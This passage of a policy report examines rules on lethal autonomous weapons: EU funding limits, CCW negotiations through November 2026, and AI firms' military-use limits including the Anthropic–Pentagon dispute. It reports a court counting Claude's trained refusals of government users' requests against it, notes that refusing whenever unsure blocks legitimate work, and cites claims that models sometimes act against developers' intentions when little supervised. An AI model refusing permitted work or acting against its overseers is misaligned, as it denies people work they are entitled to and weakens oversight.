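It is also unclear whether the ban covers research. The regulation distinguishes research projects, which receive a third of the budget, from development projects, and the ban refers only to "development". Lawyers could read that word broadly enough to include both. If it is read narrowly, the Fund could pay for the early research behind a weapon whose prototype it is not allowed to support.

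Applicants do the first ethical check themselves. The Commission then screens their self-assessment with independent experts, orders a fuller assessment where it sees a need, and must reject unacceptable proposals. ENAAT (2025), a network of groups that campaign against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". It points out that the EU excluded no company from the 2021 round under its general financial rules. That is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, since perhaps nobody applied to build a forbidden one. ENAAT's call for more openness is better supported, because outsiders cannot judge the screening without knowing which proposals raised concerns and why.

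Even a strict rule would have limited effect, because the Fund normally pays between a fifth and just over half of the cost of a prototype, and a government that wanted a forbidden weapon could cover that share itself. The rule does influence which weapons European companies develop together, and since December 2025 Ukrainian companies can join them. The rule expires with the Fund at the end of 2027 unless the next programme repeats it.

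### Parliament and the human rights commissioner

The European Parliament has asked for much more than the EU's laws provide, though its resolutions do not bind governments. In 2018 it called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons and a common EU position. *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018) reports that 82 per cent of members voted in favour. The vote was much closer in January 2021, when the Parliament adopted a report on military AI by 364 votes to 274. Janes' *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI* quotes the report's French author, Gilles Lebreton, who wanted AI to remain only a tool to assist decisions.

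The European Parliament returned to the subject on 22 January 2026, when it adopted *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026) by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions. Theatrum Belli's *Drones, épine dorsale des guerres contemporaines* (2026) reports that the text keeps a "human-in-the-loop" for lethal force and calls for limits on autonomous systems, especially swarms. As usually understood, a "human-in-the-loop" requirement is stricter than German, French or British policy.

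Most of the resolution, as the European Parliament summarises it, is about building more drones, securing supplies from outside China and defending the eastern border. The summary does not mention human approval of attacks. A member could have voted for the drones and given little thought to human approval, so the 483 votes should not be treated as a mandate for that rule.

Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, appealed to governments on 13 November 2026. The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its *AI in conflict* (2026) begins with an imagined world in which profiling turns the choice of targets into a "factory of targets", much as critics describe the Israeli programs in Gaza.

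Ancsy (2026) reports in *Európa Tanács*, an article on a Hungarian news site, that O'Flaherty accepts that AI, used responsibly, may help protect civilians or reduce military casualties. But he warns that the systems can be opaque and unpredictable, and can rely on outdated or biased data. He takes it as given that armed forces use AI, and asks whether people oversee it well enough to keep its use lawful. Before governments met in Geneva, he urged them to make meaningful human control over the use of force a legal requirement. They ended their meeting without a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

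The commissioner can draw attention to the problem but cannot require states to act. The Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence, and so does the AI convention it opened for signature in 2024. Both of the broad sets of AI rules that European governments have adopted leave out the armed forces.

### Where the other states differ

The Netherlands has used the phrase "meaningful human control" for years. In 2015 two Dutch advisory councils concluded that people could exercise such control in the "wider loop" of planning, so the phrase does not always mean that a person approves each attack. In practice the councils' view is close to the French and German position.

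States' official papers cover what they want from a treaty in more detail than who must approve a strike. In 2022 the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden joined France, Germany and others in proposing to ban autonomous weapons outside human control and regulate other autonomous weapons. Italy signed a similar paper in 2024. That year Estonia and Poland joined the United States and Britain in proposing draft articles that build on existing humanitarian law. Austria has gone furthest, hosting a conference in Vienna and leading resolutions in the UN General Assembly. Its ambassador Gregor Schusterschitz called for binding rules and limits by 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

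| State | Stated position on human control or a treaty | Access to Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Binding rules and limits by 2026 | Outside NATO |
| Ireland | Human control at the centre of new rules, in a 2021 paper signed with Austria and others | Outside NATO |
| Switzerland | Start from what compliance with humanitarian law requires (2016) | Outside NATO |
| Belgium | Parliament asked in 2018 that Belgian forces never use killer robots | Through NATO |
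| Netherlands | Meaningful human control; ban some weapons and regulate others | Through NATO; was evaluating the system in July 2026 |
| Norway and Sweden | Ban some weapons and regulate others (2022) | Through NATO |
| Italy | Ban some weapons and regulate others (2024) | Through NATO |
| Estonia | Draft articles based on existing law (2024) | Through NATO |
| Poland | Draft articles based on existing law (2024) | Through NATO, and a national contract since November 2026 |

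Closeness to Russia may explain the Polish and Estonian positions, since a state that expects an attack will be reluctant to accept limits that Russia would ignore. But Norway also borders Russia, and it signed the stricter proposal. This may be partly because of its experience in disarmament diplomacy, which includes leading the negotiations that banned cluster munitions in 2008. Ireland hosted the conference that adopted that ban, and Austria has long campaigned against nuclear weapons.

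NATO membership also seems to matter. Austria, Ireland and Switzerland are neutral (Austria under its constitutional law), so they have less reason to worry that a treaty would complicate joint operations with American forces. The arms industry is only a limited explanation, since Italy and Sweden both have large weapons makers and still supported a partial ban.

The Dutch government wants firm limits but still finds Palantir's software hard to refuse. The Dutch forces have used the company's products on a small scale since 2010, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), a digest of a report by the public broadcaster NOS. The digest says that European governments distrust Palantir but have no European alternative yet. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for one within two years.

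The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey told NOS that Maven's speed was worrying, and pointed to the 5,000 targets hit in Iran in 96 hours, an average of one every 69 seconds. Reviewers could have had longer than that for each target, because many people can work at once and some targets had been on file for years. But the pace is a fair reason for governments to ask how long the reviews took before they buy the same system.

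Poland, by contrast, has signed a contract with Palantir for Maven to support military decision-making, Adamowski (2026) reported on 30 November in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. Decision support can range from a map of friendly units to a ranked list of targets. The Polish government could make the human role clearer by publishing which of these functions its forces will use, who may approve a recommended target, and what that person must check first.

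## What have governments agreed at the United Nations?

Governments have agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and on the principle that using them lawfully requires human judgement and control. The agreement is not binding and does not require a person to approve each attack. In November 2026 governments gave an expert group two more years to write an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

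### How consensus works in the CCW

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has few rules of its own about particular weapons. Its five protocols, the latest from 2003, contain the rules on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and lasers designed to blind. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks for the newsletter Spoiler Alert, calls this a de facto veto in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Even if each party had only an independent 1 per cent chance of rejecting a text, the chance that nobody rejected it would be 0.99^128, or about 28 per cent. In practice, objections come mostly from states that are content without new rules and lose nothing if the talks fail, while states that want a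 treaty have to keep making concessions.

An advantage of consensus is that the United States, Russia, China and India all take part, so a rule they accepted would affect many of the weapons that matter. But consensus also lets a state stop others from adopting a protocol that would never bind it. The others can then negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of a ban did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

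The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a formal body open to any party. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies in full and that nobody can delegate responsibility for compliance to a machine. At the end of 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired this work and wrote a series of drafts. By September 2025, 42 states considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Also in 2025, the UN General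 Assembly asked the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

The expert group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable" of finding, choosing and lethally attacking a target without its operator stepping in.

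The drone that searches four square kilometres for a rocket launcher fits this description, because it can kill the crew and nobody confirms the attack. A ship's gun that can only destroy unmanned missiles probably does not. The description is therefore much broader than the German ministry's definition of LAWS, which covers only weapons that are meant primarily for use against people and operate without any human influence. Germany did not block the consensus, so its definition now differs from a text it accepted.

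The words about loss of life were added late. In the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft from that December, a system only had to identify, select and engage a target to be covered. That would have included a drone that could destroy an unmanned radar station but was too weak to kill anyone.

The same draft specified that a system could still be a LAWS if a person had set the parameters of its targets. Someone who programs a drone before launch is not intervening when it chooses between two trucks an hour later, but without this clarification a government might argue that the programming counts as intervening.

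The most important word in paragraph 25 may be "capable". Read literally, the paragraph always covers a weapon that has one setting for human approval and another for automatic attack, even if its crew never uses the second. This would solve the problem that some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because of their users' policy. But a LAWS is not necessarily forbidden. The report combines prohibitions on some systems with rules for others, so a navy could keep such a weapon if it complied with the rules.

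### Human judgement, but how much?

The chair presented the resulting report to the parties at a preparatory meeting on 8 September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, he said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. The report also specifies how people exercise that control and judgement. Italy's delegate added that they may do so "directly or indirectly".

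Indirect control presumably includes setting a weapon's limits before launch. If so, the report accepts human judgement exercised in advance, as Germany, France and Britain do. The requirement is meant to ensure compliance with the law, so it gives little support to the view, held by Heyns and Asaro, that a machine must not decide to kill even when it obeys the law.

Limits on targets, area and duration would do most to make prior judgement safe. The group's 2023 report had already recommended them, but only where necessary and without figures. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the chair telling delegates on 3 September 2026 that one provision in the new draft's passage on the human role was essentially in line with the 2023 language. Neither he nor France mentioned a maximum area or duration when they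 summarised the outcome five days later. The new report therefore seems to leave commanders to decide how large an area and how long a period are acceptable.

France also listed what the group had failed to include, such as a limit on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. That ability defines a SALA, the type of weapon France has renounced, so the agreed text lacks the point French policy depends on most.

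### What the report lost at the end

The chair made some cuts himself when he circulated the revised draft on 3 September. He removed one paragraph because neither "shall" nor "should" worked in it. Some delegations rejected "shall", which sounds like treaty language, and "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria regretted the removal of the paragraph, which had covered manufacturing among other things. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions could jeopardise the whole package.

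Further deletions followed within two days, and Switzerland accepted the report anyway. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the main losses in the final version:

- References to design and development have gone. These are the stages at which an engineer chooses a detection threshold or the pictures that train a detector.
- The words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability have gone too. NATO's members, including the United States, had adopted the last three as principles for their own military AI in 2021.
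- The report no longer mentions ethical considerations.
- It refers only to humanitarian law, where earlier drafts had referred to international law as a whole. (The chair's phrase, the law applicable in armed conflict, is slightly wider.)

The chair said that the measures to reduce risk are still based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect, which is close to requiring predictability without using the word. The loss of traceability matters more, because an investigator who wants to know why a drone selected a particular truck needs records, not just a general understanding of the drone.

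Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but does not say which state demanded which cut. The UN transcript of 8 September supports part of this account. Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The American delegate said only that the group had run out of time on some subjects, such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review.

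The report still matters because Russia, the United States and Austria have all accepted a common description. The American delegate said the group had long been unable to agree on one.

### Does it reach decision-support systems?

Paragraph 25 does not cover software that recommends a target to an officer who then approves or refuses it, because a person intervenes. It would not cover the use of Maven before the Minab strike. Nor would it cover Lavender, however briefly the officers looked at each name, because even a poor review is human intervention.

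Software in a network is a different case. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. This would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording requires only that the components operate together. For example, one sensor might find a vehicle, an analysis program select it and a distant gun fire, and the combination could change from one attack to the next.

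The chair told delegates that the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari doubts it. He thinks an analysis program might count as part of a weapon system merely because it can feed information to an autonomous weapon, in which case states might have to review it under Article 36. He does not know whether governments intended this.

The wider reading would help close the gap in British policy between a program that selects targets and the separate gun that fires at them. But it could become unworkable if it required a weapon review for every map server and weather feed. A sensible limit would be to include software that identifies or selects the target and exclude software that only supplies background data.

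*AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the separate UN discussions on military AI as a new forum. Those discussions have so far produced no rules on how an officer should check a list of targets.

### Three formulas for the human role

Much of the argument in Geneva was about wording. Many campaigners and the ICRC want "meaningful human control". France, Germany and others prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and has consistently opposed the other two phrases, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law of war institute.

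The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. In American usage, judgement means that people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not that they control it manually. The directive also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions.

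It is unclear whether the Pentagon has revised these rules. In June 2026 the president ordered an update, due in September. A paper on target selection (Sari 2026) cites the January 2023 version. Accounts of the November talks mention a new Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons but no new directive, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use for comparison.

| Use of force | Meaningful human control | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
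|---|---|---|---|
| A ship fires automatically on missiles in a sector its crew has checked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A drone without a radio link hunts launchers over empty country for an hour | Disputed; many campaigners would refuse | Allowed if people have tested the drone and set its limits | Allowed after senior approval |
| The same drone hunts over a town | Not allowed | Probably not allowed, but no fixed rule excludes it | Not excluded by the formula, though the law may forbid it |
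| A drone picks out individual soldiers by itself | Not allowed on most readings | Depends on the setting | Not excluded by the formula |
| An officer approves a house from a software list in 20 seconds | Fails the standard, if it applies to software at all | Outside the formula, which concerns weapons | Outside the directive |

The formulas differ less than one might expect from the dispute, since each contains an adjective that nobody has defined. "Meaningful" sets a minimum, because a government that relies on it has to show that someone understood the weapon and had real power over it. "Appropriate" and "context-appropriate" set no minimum, so what they require can shrink with the circumstances. The Franco-German formula requires control as well as judgement, so it is harder to satisfy with a decision that nobody could enforce after launch.

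None of the three adjectives prevailed. In September the chair and the American delegate both spoke of "control and human judgment", without an adjective. The conditions that go with a formula probably matter more than its adjective. A ten-minute limit would change how someone planned the drone's flight over the town, while the word "meaningful" would give them little guidance.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

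The expert group had recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. At the meeting on 8 September, Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United States asked for several years of work to clarify existing law, including voluntary exchanges about how states apply it. It also spoke of developing an instrument, which made its position sound more flexible than Russia's.

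European governments disagreed over how hard to push. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and said more deliberation would settle nothing. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept one that mixed binding and political parts. France said the mandate could be for negotiations, but it was ready to help find one that everyone accepted. Britain asked for a way forward with broad support and did not call for negotiations.

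In October, seven states proposed finishing a draft protocol within a year. Jurist, a legal news site, names them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. According to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. The next day Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a draft with a later deadline.

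| | Seven states | Schialer's draft | Mandate adopted on 21 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate | Negotiate | "Elaborate, by consensus" |
| Result | Draft protocol | Draft protocol | "An instrument" |
| Time | 25 days in 2027 | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Two years, 2027 and 2028 |
| Binding? | Yes | Yes | To be decided after the drafting |

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights. Later that week a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates then weakened the proposal in private.

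By Thursday evening, the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night it became a protocol again, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

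Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" may change little in practice, since the group will be drafting a text either way. Removing "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because a delegation that wants a ban can no longer cite the mandate to insist that the instrument include one. Adopting the result as a protocol in 2028 will again require consensus.

### Who blocked the treaty?

Accounts differ on which countries caused the November conference to fail. The Guardian, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), attributes the failure to Russian objections. Jurist blames the United States as well, as does CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold's headline names both countries, but in his account of the last hours, Russia refuses the wording.

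UN proceedings before the conference show that Russia and the United States both opposed a mandate to negotiate. Russia had said so openly in September, and on 29 October both countries voted against a resolution in the First Committee, the part of the General Assembly that deals with disarmament. There is no public record of the last night in Geneva, so reports of it depend on what delegates told journalists. Most likely, both countries weakened the proposal during the week and Russia rejected the final compromise. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted that compromise if Russia had.

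The resolution called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold reports that it passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Israel, Belarus and North Korea also voted against, so Russia and Belarus were the only European states to oppose it. Løvold does not name the countries that abstained, so his count does not show whether Britain and every EU member voted in favour.

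The 163 votes are an overwhelming result, but they can't be counted as votes for a treaty, because an instrument can also be a set of voluntary guidelines. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports the campaign's figure of 130, which covers states that favour binding rules in general. On any of these counts, a majority vote in the CCW would probably have launched negotiations.

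### Is existing law enough?

Russia, the United States and others reply that these weapons are already covered by humanitarian law, under which an indiscriminate attack is illegal whether a person or a program picks the target. Russia adds that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm attacks cause, and India warns against stigmatising new technology or writing rules that it will soon make outdated. A treaty with limits based on 2026 detectors might look arbitrary by 2030.

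The reply is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons operate in a legal vacuum. It is a less convincing reason to have no written rules, because governments that accept the same law disagree about whether a commander may judge an attack in advance. A court might eventually settle this, but probably only after a strike had killed someone, and only if it could obtain the records. Austria told the September meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

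The American proposal for voluntary exchanges would help somewhat. States rarely publish their weapon reviews, and an army could learn a lot from how another tests its drones. But each government would choose what to reveal, and would be least likely to reveal tests its own weapons had failed.

Supporters of a treaty want to set some limits now. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog on 3 December, urged governments to return to a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

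A ban based on the target would be easier to apply than any of the three formulas. An inspector might be able to tell from a drone's software that it recognises human bodies, but not how carefully a commander had thought before launch. The ban would also not affect a ship's missile defence. It would not protect the crew of a rocket launcher, or the family in the farmhouse beside it, unless it also covered weapons that target people "in practice", as Türk wants. That addition would bring back much of the argument about context.

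Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people will now have to look outside the CCW, where a majority could adopt a treaty without Russian or American consent. The remaining objection is that the states most likely to use such weapons would stay out. The treaty would bind Austria and Ireland, which have little use for these weapons. Joining would be harder for Germany or Poland, whose forces might have to fight a Russian army that had accepted no limits. A ban on weapons that target people, with an exception for those that attack missiles, drones and vehicles, would put them at the least disadvantage, but their soldiers could still be attacked with the kind of drones they were forbidden to use.

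## What limits have AI companies set on military use?

Anthropic refused to let the US armed forces use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It accepted most other military work, including work that leads to strikes. The Pentagon wanted a contract without these exceptions and excluded Anthropic when it refused. OpenAI says it has the same limits, but its contract allows "all lawful purposes". A supplier often cannot see whether a customer on a classified network keeps to the limits in its contract.

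### What Anthropic accepted and refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The terms were looser than those for commercial customers and permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Anthropic's chief executive also listed operational planning among the military's uses of Claude.

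The terms always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without any human in the loop. He did not rule them out permanently. He thought they might prove important for national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

Anthropic therefore drew its line at the decision to attack. A program that ranks targets for an officer is permitted, however briefly the officer looks at them, so the two exceptions would not have kept Claude out of Maven during the strikes on Iran. But Claude would probably not be allowed to control a drone that searches four square kilometres and picks a launcher by itself. For its own product, Anthropic was asking for more human involvement than German, French or British policy requires.

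In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Language models sometimes act against their developers' intentions, and the risk grows when they work with little supervision. His argument about surveillance was partly legal. He wrote that AI allows forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

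### The demand for all lawful uses

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but kept these two. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in either of the ways they ruled out, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). If that was true, the dispute was mainly about who decides how the military may use AI.

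The Pentagon also had a practical objection. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders offered to make exceptions to the limits only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask. A ship's crew with 33 seconds to stop a missile would not have time to call. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

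On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them.

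Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower, applying only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

### Two laws and two rulings

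The Pentagon relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising the Pentagon, and that the evidence did not support calling the company a security risk. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin did not order the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms, and it remained free to choose another supplier.

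On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had given such refusals less weight. The refusal she considered involved the Centers for Disease Control, a health agency that had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

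The Californian judgment therefore cancelled one designation and left the other in force, as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) point out in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The exclusion remains in force unless the court overturns it.

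The Pentagon has not waited for the outcome to switch models. Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of its classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that he shared Anthropic's limits. His company then signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its system for "all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the contract is compatible with those limits because the models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates, and not on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone.

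Keeping the model off the drone rules out one kind of autonomous weapon, because a drone cut off by jamming could not reach the model. It does not stop a model in a data centre from selecting a truck and sending the coordinates to a gun. British policy has the same gap. The contract also forbids the Pentagon from letting OpenAI's system direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive does not ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, so the clause adds little to the rules the Pentagon already sets for itself.

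OpenAI's technical safeguards are stronger. Briefly's *OpenAI shares its contract language and 'red lines'* quotes the company as saying that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and that "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop". These personnel are company staff who oversee the model, not officers who approve each attack. These safeguards give OpenAI more power to interfere with military work than Anthropic had, although the Pentagon cited the fear of such interference as one reason for excluding Anthropic. The Pentagon could reply that a supplier that has accepted use for all lawful purposes has less reason to interfere.

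Google has loosened its published limits. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, it promised not to build weapons or other technology made mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It removed that promise in February 2025, and its principles now call for "appropriate human oversight". That July, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that these contracts covered prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". By September the government had released a contract for classified use of OpenAI's models, but not yet Google's equivalent documents. Hegseth's order on lawful use applies to any supplier.

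### Suppliers to European forces

The German company Helsing makes weapons as well as software, so it cannot keep its products away from the use of force, as Anthropic tried to do. When it announced its HX-2 attack drone in December 2024, it promised that a human operator would stay in or on the loop for all critical decisions. It also advertised that the drone could find and engage targets without a continuous data connection. If the connection fails, an operator on the loop cannot intervene, so Helsing can keep its promise only through decisions the operator has already made.

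Helsing could still enforce a limit better than most suppliers by building it into the drone. For example, the software could refuse to start an attack unless an operator had confirmed the target while the drone's communication link still worked. This limit would hold even if Helsing never learned where the drone was flying. But an army that wanted it removed could ask for a different version, or change the code itself if its contract gave it access.

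Mistral AI, the French defence ministry's partner, releases many of its models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which contains no restrictions on use. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, so an army would not need Mistral's permission to connect one to a targeting system. Mistral can attach conditions to models it sells under other contracts, but a customer who disliked those conditions could often use an Apache-licensed model instead.

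Palantir says it cannot switch off NATO's version of Maven. If that is true, it also could not shut the system off to stop an army that broke the terms of its contract.

### Can a supplier enforce its limits?

The table compares how much control a supplier has over a model once the armed forces are using it. The middle column follows OpenAI's own description.

| | Claude Gov on a classified network | OpenAI's models in its cloud | A model the army has downloaded |
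|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier check requests? | No | Yes, with classifiers and cleared staff | No |
| Can it block a request? | Only through refusals trained into the model | Yes | Only through trained refusals, which the army may be able to remove |
| Can it change or withdraw the model? | No, but it can stop supplying new versions | Yes | No |

Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not read the Pentagon's requests and could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the scoring software could not block anything. If an officer had broken the terms, the company would probably have learned of it from a newspaper or a business partner.

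According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned another supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the work. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael nevertheless cited the episode as a reason to consider the company a risk, which may lead other suppliers to conclude that it is safer not to ask such questions.

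A supplier can train a model to refuse forbidden uses without having to see how the model is used, but the model then has to recognise a forbidden use from the request alone. "Which of these photographs shows a launcher?" could come from an analyst or from a program that passes the answer straight to a gun. Training a model to refuse whenever it is unsure would block a lot of legitimate work, and the D.C. Circuit counted such refusals against Claude.

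A supplier that runs its own cloud can look for patterns across many requests. Suppose military users send a million requests a day, 100 of them for a forbidden purpose. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would flag 90 forbidden requests and about 1,000 permitted ones. Eight people working 12-hour shifts could spend five minutes on each flagged request. The supplier could afford these reviewers, but they would also need to know what the armed forces did with the answers, and a security clearance alone does not entitle them to that information.

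Company engineers may learn more from daily work with the armed forces. Biddle quotes the researcher Sophia Goodfriend, who says the contracts have them "working in lockstep" with the department. These engineers are well placed to notice that a tool for sorting reports is now being used to nominate targets. But secrecy rules limit whom they can tell, and they would be reporting their employer's paying customer.

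A company's last resort is to withdraw its product. Scientific American reports that this can disrupt the military's work for a while, because staff have to remove the model from each system separately and its replacement needs new security approvals. But withdrawal rarely ends the military use. After Google left Project Maven, Palantir developed it further, and the Pentagon replaced Claude within months. Michael now says relying on a single model was a mistake. With several suppliers, one company's refusal will matter even less, unless the others refuse too.

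### Who should decide?

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company cannot build its product into military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He says those who answer to the American people should set the terms of war, not corporations seeking profit. The appeals court's majority similarly held that the president and the defence secretary must determine "how best to balance the competing risks". Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and a company can change its limits at any time, as Google did. An armed force with 30 software suppliers would also struggle to plan an operation around 30 different ethical policies.

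The usual reply is that a supplier may decline to sell a product for uses in which it is unreliable. A drone camera maker can refuse to sell its camera for use in fog if it knows the camera would mistake tractors for tanks, and the government can buy another. Such a refusal resembles a veto only if the government has no alternative or the supplier can interrupt an operation already under way. Anthropic could not interrupt operations, and it had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

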